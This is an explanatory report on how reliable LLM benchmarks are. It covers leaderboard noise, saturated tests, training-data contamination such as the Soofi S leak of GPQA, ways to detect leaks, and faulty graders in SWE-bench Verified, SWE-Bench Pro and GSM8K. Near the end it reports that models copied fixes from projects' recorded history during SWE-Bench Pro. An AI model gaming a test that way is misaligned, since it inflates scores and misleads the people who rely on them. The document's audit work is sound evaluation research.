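Longer rankings have the same problem. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the evidence did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better. Neighbours on a long list are bound to have similar scores, so the first model may still be better than the hundredth.

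*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found that models in neighbouring places were often indistinguishable, in rankings of ten models scored by model judges. Some of the noise in these rankings comes from the judge, which can give a different verdict when it marks the same answer again. The study repeatedly resampled the prompts and the judge's verdicts, and counted neighbours as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in less than 95% of the resamples.

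Better statistics can help distinguish models with close scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. If two models score about 50% and the evaluator treats their scores as independent, one must lead by 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question can reduce it to between 2 and 4.

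Another of Wang's examples uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. A question-by-question comparison put one ahead by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. Evaluators may therefore still be able to separate leading models that seem tied if they run the benchmark many times.

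However, running an agent repeatedly is expensive and cannot remove the luck of which questions are in the test. Agent benchmarks are also often small. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, has fewer than 100 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as that of one model's score. With 100 tasks, one attempt per task and scores near 80%, that is 4 points, so a lead has to be about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. A small benchmark can therefore become useless for comparing closely matched models long before any model scores 95% on it.

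### When a near-perfect score is good news

If the items in a saturated benchmark are sound and models can do nearly all of them, the models have probably mastered the task, at least in the form the benchmark tests. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that models with high scores on a task also tend to answer consistently when a question is reworded. A model that had only learned to recognize particular wordings should be less consistent. The study did not cover deliberate attempts to mislead a model, so its findings may not apply to them.

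High scores can also hide real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, point out that researchers tend to retire a benchmark once scores level off at 90% to 95%, assuming that faulty items account for the remaining errors. To test this, the team took subsets of 15 such benchmarks, inspected every item that at least one of several models got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

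Faulty items accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned tests, no model got everything right. One item describes somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. Asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. These were models from January 2025, and newer ones may well have overcome these errors. In the old scores, the errors looked like the noise that remains when models have nearly solved a test.

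The last few points of accuracy can matter a great deal in use. A company that processes a million documents would get half as many mistakes from a model that is right 99% of the time as from one that is right 98% of the time. If an evaluator compares only the models' overall scores, an observed gap between 98% and 99% becomes statistically significant only at about 1,100 items, and one between 99.8% and 99.9% only at about 11,500. The rarer the mistakes, the more items an evaluator needs to compare their rates. Every item also has to be free of error, and few benchmarks come close to meeting both requirements.

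A test that has saturated for the best models may still distinguish weaker ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on either, perhaps because a score near the maximum would add little, though developers can have other reasons for omitting a benchmark. A buyer then has no shared score showing how far an Indian model is behind the frontier, even though the old tests could still measure that gap.

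Akhtar and Reuel warn that when regulators write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules, the list often cannot keep up as benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because its high scores can convince people that a question about models' abilities has been settled.

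## Test questions in the training data

A near-perfect score is weaker evidence of ability if the model was trained on the test questions. This problem, called contamination, is the best-known objection to public benchmarks, but it is hard to measure in most frontier models because their developers keep the training data secret. The best evidence comes from open models, whose training data anyone can search, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model on a test and measure the effect.

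### How the questions get in

Test questions get into training data most simply when a web scrape copies the benchmark's own public file. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* tracks how many benchmark items appear in large text collections. The rate for SQuAD, a reading test, ranges from 1.5% to 40.1% depending on the collection, while the rate for WinoGrande, a test of common sense, is 0.0% in all of them.

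Test questions also spread separately from the benchmark file. People post solutions on forums, teachers use the questions in course material, and researchers copy them into new datasets. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the excerpts from the top five results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. Some of these pages may be the original sources of the questions. A developer who deleted every copy of the benchmark file could still train on these pages.

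Developers now also train on large amounts of text written by other models, which often paraphrase or translate existing documents. If the original document contains a test item, so does the new version, but in different words. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may pick up test material by learning from another model's output.

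A developer may deliberately add test items to the training data to raise a score. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because the data can look the same when the items were included by accident. Some developers openly train on reworded versions of a benchmark's official practice questions, which does not leak the test. In 2026, one such dataset led to an unusually well-documented accidental leak.

### How Soofi S came to train on GPQA

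In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Its training data included reworded questions, in both languages, from 25 standard benchmarks. The developers' own report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), describes these as paraphrases of training splits, the parts of a benchmark that its creators set aside for training.

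GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, has no training split, but all of its test questions carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets. The German consortium that built the language model Soofi S used software that selected data by this label, so all of GPQA ended up in the training data, including GPQA Diamond, a widely reported subset of 198 questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outsiders found reworded versions of the questions in the published data soon after the release. The consortium then audited the rest of the dataset and found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, none of which it had used to evaluate the model.

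Nobody had noticed a problem during training. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% without a sudden jump, and the rise looked like its progress on other tests. Its final score on GPQA Diamond was 9.6 points above that of Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. Droste and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to a late training phase rich in reasoning material. That phase included the reworded test questions.

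It is still unclear how much the leak raised the score. The two models' training data differed in many other ways, and on 198 questions a gap of 9.6 points is only about two standard errors. The consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages of all 16 models in its comparison, which left their order unchanged. It also now compares its training data with the test questions instead of relying on labels. Project members reasonably cite the episode as an argument for openness, since the 43.4% score would probably still be accepted if the data had been secret.

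### What a leak is worth

Let a be a model's accuracy on items it has not seen, m its accuracy on leaked items, and c the share of the benchmark that leaked. The observed score is then

score = (1 − c)a + cm

Suppose a model's true accuracy (a) is 60%, the share of test questions that leaked into its training data (c) is 20%, and its accuracy on those leaked questions (m) is 95%. Its score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%, so the leak adds 7 points. A clean model that scores 65% would rank below it, even though the clean model is 5 points better. In general, a leak adds c(m − a), so weaker models have more to gain. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 1 point from the same leak.

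It is easy to overestimate m. In the Soofi S case the whole test appears to have leaked, so c is 1 and the score equals m. The model was trained on reworded versions of the questions, among 27 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), yet m was only 43.4% on a test where blind guessing gives 25%.

An auditor who can search the training data may estimate a model's accuracy without the leak by scoring only the questions that have no match there. This works if leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, but leaked ones are often easier because people copy and discuss easy, popular questions more. A model would do better on those anyway, so the gap between the two groups exaggerates the effect of the leak. The estimate also assumes that seeing some questions does not help with the others, and recent experiments cast doubt on that.

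### Searching the data

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) groups detection methods by whether they need access to the training data or the model's internals, to the probabilities the model gives to words, or only to its answers.

Developers usually cut each test item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and search the training data for each run. If one run matches, or enough of them do, they delete the training document or flag the item. The method is fast and simple, but it requires the training data and fails when the wording changes. If somebody turned the MMLU problem about daps and yaps into a story about foreign coins, no run of 13 words would match, but the calculation would be the same.

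Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item, pose a more general one, or supply the key idea for solving it. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and used a language model to check the closest pairs. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming contest problems in CodeForces.

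They then reproduced the filters that several developers had described and ran them on the duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13-word overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50-character match) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters were mostly designed to find copied text, so their low figures are unsurprising. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another programmer's function that does the same thing. Programmers often write such functions, and a model that learned the technique from ordinary code has learned what the exercise tests. MBPP's 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that its scores are false. The 76% for CodeForces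 is more troubling, because contest problems are supposed to require some original thinking.

Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end processors. That covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pretraining data, the general text a model trains on first. The judge also missed some duplicates, so the true rates are probably higher.

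### Looking for traces in the model

Investigators who don't have the training data have to examine the model instead. Training on a text raises the probabilities that the model gives to that text's words. In a likelihood test, the investigator feeds the model a benchmark item, records the probability the model gives to each word, and compares the results with those for similar text that the model cannot have seen. Some versions use only the least likely words, since few words in a memorized text should have very low probabilities.

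Checking for leaked questions by the probabilities a model assigns to their text requires access to those probabilities, which the operator of a closed model can withhold. The test can also produce false positives, because a question in standard exam language gets high probabilities whether or not it leaked. It can miss leaks too, since a paraphrase in the training data may barely affect the probabilities of the original wording.

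An item-order test avoids the problem of predictable wording. If a benchmark's items are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The investigator joins the items in their published order, computes the probability of the whole sequence, and repeats this with, say, 99 random orders. If the model has not seen the file, the chance that the published order will be the most probable of the 100 is 1 in 100. More shuffles can provide stronger evidence. But the test also needs the model's probabilities, and it detects only copies that keep the published order. It misses items that leaked one at a time through forums, rewritten items, and files that the developer's own software shuffled.

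Both tests can miss questions that leak during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In this stage, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for right answers, which strengthens the reasoning that led to them. A leaked question can therefore become easier for the model without its text becoming any more probable. In the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error, but the researchers could find it only because the data was open.

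Anyone who can send a model text and read its reply can run a completion probe. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each MMLU question they used, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. Knowing the subject should not be enough to produce the exact wording of a wrong answer. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average. When the researchers instead hid a word in the question, the models restored it 47.4% of the time. OpenAI has also probed models for the answers to SWE-bench tasks.

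Reddy and Karmakar conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization, but that figure is probably far too high. A good language model, like a human reader, can often guess a missing word from its context. It may even be able to guess a missing wrong option if, for example, the other three are 10, 20 and 30. The set-up may also have been faulty, since in a related experiment DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29%, barely better than chance, on the unaltered questions.

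That experiment compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases, as expected if the models partly relied on familiar wording. But GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points, and a paraphrase can also change accuracy by making a question clearer or introducing a mistake. With only 100 questions, some of the changes may also be due to chance.

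A model that fails a completion probe may still have trained on the test questions. If it trained on a reworded question, it may answer correctly without being able to reproduce the original, and reinforcement learning on a question can improve its answers without teaching it the text. Probes are most convincing when a model reproduces long, arbitrary text that nobody could work out.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

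Other methods detect leaks by their effect on scores, so in principle they can also detect paraphrased test questions. One method is to compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Benchmarks that keep adding problems labeled with their publication dates, such as LiveCodeBench, make this possible for closed models.

However, the newer items may be harder. A second model whose training data ended before either group appeared can help check this. Suppose the first model scores 70% on the older items and 55% on the newer ones, while the second scores 50% and 45%. Greater difficulty could explain about 5 points of the first model's 15-point drop, leaving about 10 that may come from contamination. This estimate depends on accurate dates, but a developer may continue training a model on newer material after the stated cutoff,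 and a new contest problem may be a reworded old one.

Investigators can also write a new version of the benchmark, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, which imitates GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. According to Cheng and colleagues, its makers wrote the problems by hand, checked them in three rounds, and matched GSM8K's style, difficulty and human success rate. A model that does clearly worse on the new version has probably learned something specific to the original.

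Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an accuracy drop of up to 13% on GSM1k. That figure comes from an early version of the study, and the researchers later lowered the maximum to 8%. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Testing with a matched benchmark like GSM1k requires no special access to the model, but somebody has to write and check all the new questions. If those questions are accidentally slightly harder than the originals, every model will look contaminated.

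### How much models forget

When researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data, they know exactly what leaked and can train a matching model without it. *The Contamination Paradox* points out that the results seem to conflict, because leaks have a large effect in some studies and almost none in others. The effect depends largely on how many copies of the questions a model sees and how much other text follows them.

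Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which contains 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models that had not seen the test. At around 100 copies, they jumped towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, because models this small cannot do competition mathematics and had only memorised the test.

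The recitation was also easy to disrupt. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorized text.

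By the study's figures, 100 copies of the test make up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The same share of Soofi S's training text would be nearly 400,000 copies. The comparison is rough, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but ordinary accidental contamination would not come close to 2%.

Models can also forget leaked test questions if they train for long enough. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found that even minor contamination raised scores when models trained on this amount of text. With more than five times as much, models could forget items that they had seen 144 times. Many current models train on far more text than that. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of its training, Meta's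 Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. Four copies of an item raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. The gain from 144 copies remained large probably because the copies were spread over the whole run, so the last ones came shortly before the end. A model needs to train on a good deal of fresh text after a leak to forget the leaked items. Soofi S trained on more than 40 times the Chinchilla amount, but the GPQA questions appeared in roughly the last quarter of its training.

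The effect of test questions in the training data may return after it has disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start. By the end, the contaminated models were hardly better than clean ones. They then gave both groups the same uncontaminated further training, either on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the contaminated models moved ahead by 2 to 4 points.

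Each of these leads is weak evidence on its own. Two independent scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions can differ by almost 4 points by chance, and the study's error bars don't include variation between training runs. The lead's reappearance in almost all the models is stronger evidence. Testing a model right after pretraining may therefore miss a leak that affects the version people use.

The kind of further training mattered too. After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models had a larger lead on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that had not leaked. After reinforcement learning, they led on both, though by less on GSMPlus. Someone who compared the two tests after reinforcement learning would therefore underestimate how much the leak had contributed. It is debatable whether the gain that carried over to GSMPlus counts as inflation, since the models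 had become better at similar new problems. This transfer seemed to grow with model size, but the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

### When close copies help with unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues found a stronger spillover when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded test items. They reworded half of MuSR, a set of 250 long reasoning puzzles, and added worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, although the training data contained copies from only one. Training on examples that only resembled MuSR in their embeddings made little difference.

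The researchers call this shallow generalization: a model improves at a benchmark's own type of question but not at the wider ability. The evidence that the wider ability did not improve is weak here. They used another set of mystery puzzles as a comparison, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles both before and after, so a moderate improvement would probably not have shown up in its scores.

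Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming test, which looks more like ordinary learning than a false score.

The team also tested a level of contamination that it considers realistic. It took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with reworded MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the test than models trained without the puzzles.

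The experiment may not have been realistic. The researchers took the rate of four copies per 10,000 examples from MBPP, but they had found no copies of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. They copied 125 items at once, so one benchmark made up 5% of the training examples, and they trained on each example ten times. Part of Olmo 3's gain also came from a decline in the clean model's score. The experiment shows that spillover can happen at a moderate dose, but it gives little idea of how many points spillover adds to a typical published score.

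Spillover would also undermine the usual correction. If a leak raises accuracy on the unleaked items by g, the score becomes

score = (1 − c)(a + g) + cm

With the earlier numbers and a g of 10 points, the benchmark score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%. Removing every leaked item would lower it to 70%, still 10 points above the model's true accuracy of 60%.

### What outsiders can show about closed models

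Outsiders can sometimes prove that a closed model was trained on particular test items, but they cannot rule out such training. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from a test, training on that passage is by far the most likely explanation. A model that doesn't reproduce the passage may still have been trained on a paraphrase, or it may have lost the exact wording while keeping some of the benefit to its score.

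Twin tests and dated items are the best evidence available on how much leaked questions raise scores, though neither is very precise. When a model scores about 80% on both GSM8K and its twin, GSM1k, which has roughly 1,200 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so a drop has to exceed 3 points to stand out from chance. If a model answers 95% of leaked questions correctly and 80% of the others, leaking a fifth of GSM8K would raise its score by only 3 points. A leak that large could therefore have happened without clearly showing up on the twin test. Twin tests are better at ruling out a large effect. If a closed model does about as well on well-matched new questions, memorized answers cannot account for much of its score.

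The inflation formula also sets limits. Suppose there is good reason to think that no more than a share c of a benchmark leaked. Even if the model got all the leaked items right, its accuracy on the others must be at least

(score − c) / (1 − c)

If 20% of a test's questions leaked and a model scored 67%, it must have answered at least about 59% of the other questions correctly, even if it got every leaked question right. For a score of 95%, that minimum is about 94%, and it is still 90% if half the test leaked. A partial leak of answers therefore cannot explain a very high score by itself, although close copies of the other questions in the training data may have helped. If the whole test may have leaked, no such minimum can be calculated.

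Developers know far more about their training data than outsiders do, but even they may not know everything in it. A company's statement that it filtered out test items mainly rules out literal copies, as the low removal rates for rewritten problems suggest. The developers of Soofi S had full access to their data but learned about the GPQA questions from outsiders.

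## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Leaked questions raise a model's score, but mistakes in the answer key or the grader more often lower it by marking correct answers wrong. Some mistakes instead give the model credit for wrong answers.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes errors in widely used tests that reject correct answers or give credit to bad ones. One MMLU question asks what a parsimonious model is in statistics. The correct answer is a model that explains the data with as few variables as possible, but the key gives a model with too many. For one GSM8K problem, the key correctly gives $7, but the grading software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a request for help with moving a restaurant's accounts from paper to computer. Its grader gave credit to any answer that recommended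 consulting a professional, whatever else it said.

Someone who knows the subject can usually spot a wrong answer key by reading it. Faulty graders are harder to find because the reviewer also has to read the models' answers. In coding benchmarks, a reviewer has to imagine every reasonable solution that the hidden tests might reject.

### Hidden tests that reject working code

In 2024 OpenAI screened the original SWE-bench to remove this kind of fault. Three reviewers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if even one of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Roughly 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI used 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified.

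With the same agent software, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed screening, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the rejected tasks, so at least some of those could be solved even though they were unfair.

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It examined the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI reported on 23 February 2026 that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

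In 49 tasks the hidden tests were too strict and required details the description never mentioned. One comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had reported that its diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed the problem wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the project's new tests load that function by name. An agent that makes type hints appear in the diagrams without creating a function of that name still fails the task, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

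In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for work that the description had not asked for. SymPy, the algebra library, has a function that finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function missed x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, in which case both remainders are zero. The programmer who fixed this also fixed two other reported problems in the same change. The hidden tests cover all three problems, but the task description contains only the report about zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other defects.

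All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, and the Pylint case suggests how. The request is clear and the tests agree with the original fix, so a reviewer who compares the tests with the fix may see nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone solves the problem differently. By 2026 OpenAI could use a strong model's 64 attempts at each task to see where to look for faults.

### Passing an unfair test from memory

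An overly strict test can end up measuring whether a model has seen the original fix, because the fix contains details that the test requires but the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

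To find out how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question another of its models, GPT-5.2, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original fix and hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A model judge rated how much new information each reply contained. In the cases with the strongest signs of contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied too much of the answer itself.

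All three models could recall material from some tasks. Given part of a sentence about a login problem in Django, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including the exact condition the fix added. Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the description and the new code when given only a task number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, along with the lines beneath it. This last example is weaker evidence of an unfair advantage because the original fix deleted those lines, so an agent taking the test can read them in the project's code anyway.

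The probe shows that models from three developers had seen some of the fixes, but not how many, because OpenAI published examples without a count of affected tasks.

### Where an honest score should stall

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%. If models fail all the faulty tasks, the record of 80.9% in February 2026 was already close to the maximum, and the model that held it had solved about 97% of the sound tasks.

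A model can exceed the ceiling, though. One that solved all 418 other tasks plus the 31 faulty ones that GPT-5.2 passed would score 89.8%. Memory can explain some of those extra passes. Others may come from good guesses, since a programmer who knows Pylint well might also choose the name get_annotation. A score above 84% is therefore a reason to check which faulty tasks the model passed, but it doesn't prove contamination by itself.

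As with leaked questions, the score s and the share b of faulty tasks limit how accurate the model can be on the rest. Depending on whether it passed all of the faulty tasks or none, its accuracy on the sound ones lies between

(s − b) / (1 − b) and s / (1 − b)

with the upper figure capped at 100%. For a score of 80.9% and a faulty share of 16.4%, the range is 77% to 97%. Six points on the benchmark, the whole gain of the previous six months, are only 30 tasks. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved would be enough to produce such a gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

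The audit also covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least one solution, but some may also accept incomplete repairs. Such tests would raise scores, and the true share of faulty tasks could be higher than 16.4%.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, released in September 2025. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

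An automatic filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a programmer could fill from the rest of the project. A researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The engineers were asked to form their own view before reading the automatic analysis, but they knew the tasks had been flagged. On the other hand, neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them were not counted.

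The audit sorted the faults into four groups. Two of them, strict tests and incomplete descriptions, were familiar from SWE-bench Verified. The third was misleading descriptions, which pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. These three tend to lower scores. The fourth, lax tests, raises them, because tests that check too little of the requested feature let incomplete work pass. The agents and the engineers disagreed most about lax tests, which the agents named as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

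A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks, because no model could exceed 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Lax tests explain only part of the difference.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Score from solving every sound task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Score from also passing every task with lax tests | 76.7% | 75.3% |
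| Points of the 80.3% left to explain | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The leading model must therefore have passed at least roughly 25 to 40 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made it fail. The reviewers may have called some tasks broken that were only difficult. The model may also have guessed the missing requirements or known the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying fixes from the projects' recorded history during the test.

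With 30% of the tasks broken, the formula above puts the model's accuracy on the sound tasks anywhere from 72% to 100%, so 80.3% could be too high or too low. A lead of a few points over another model means very little, because broken tasks could account for all of it.

The rise from 23.3% is much harder to attribute to faulty tasks. Even if the first model passed no broken tasks, it solved at most a third of the sound ones, while the later model solved at least 72% of the sound ones. Faulty tasks can't account for that difference, although copied or remembered fixes could account for some of it.

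OpenAI has a stake in these findings because its models compete on both benchmarks. But outside researchers had already raised similar concerns. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that peer-reviewed studies had reported contamination and errors in the reference answers for years, and calls for leaderboards to show a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

OpenAI attributes the faults to how both benchmarks were made. Programmers on open-source projects often settle the details of a change in long discussions, and they write tests to check the specific solution they chose. They did not intend those tests to judge code written by someone who had seen only the original request.

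### The claim that 42% of GSM8K is wrong

Tests with multiple-choice or short written answers have simpler graders, but they also contain many errors. Truong and colleagues looked for errors in nine benchmarks by calculating how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others, using results from 40 to 91 models on each benchmark. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model that does well overall should be more likely to answer any given question correctly. When strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the correlation is negative, and a wrong answer key is one likely reason.

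Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Precision@50 is the share of those questions that are invalid. It measures how well the method finds errors, but it is a poor guide to how common errors are in the whole benchmark, because the method chose those questions for being suspicious.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* nevertheless gives these results as error rates, ranging from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. This seems wrong in two ways. First, the 42 is almost certainly a number of questions, since Truong and colleagues report a top result of 84%, which is 42 out of 50. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study confirms that the numbers in the original chart are counts. The AI Index chart also includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible for a share of 50 questions because each question is worth 2%. Second, even the correct percentage,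 84%, would describe only the suspicious questions, not the whole benchmark.

In the next table, the AI Index figures are treated as counts. The last column shows each count divided by the number of questions in the whole test, which is the lowest error rate consistent with the experts' findings.

| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 checked | Precision@50 | Minimum error rate of the whole test |
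|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |

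There is a better estimate for GSM8K, which Vendrow and colleagues had already reviewed. They labeled 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Truong and colleagues also give a figure of about 5%, which doesn't match that count. Their own expert found 16 more invalid questions, bringing the total to just over 10%. In one problem, a $20,000 car loses value at a constant rate of 21% per year for three years. The key subtracts $4,200 each year to get $7,400, but the phrase usually means taking 21% off the remaining value each year, which gives about $9,861.

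Grading software may have caused more errors than the questions did. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied their data, and judged about 30 invalid. Around 28 of those had grading faults, such as the software failing to match "15.0" with "15". One was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. The grading faults came from HELM's software, so another evaluator could use the same questions and have few of them.

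The Stanford HAI news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gets the study wrong in a different way. It reports that the researchers reviewed thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in 20 invalid. The study covered nine benchmarks, and the one in 20 appears to be the estimated share of faulty questions in GSM8K.

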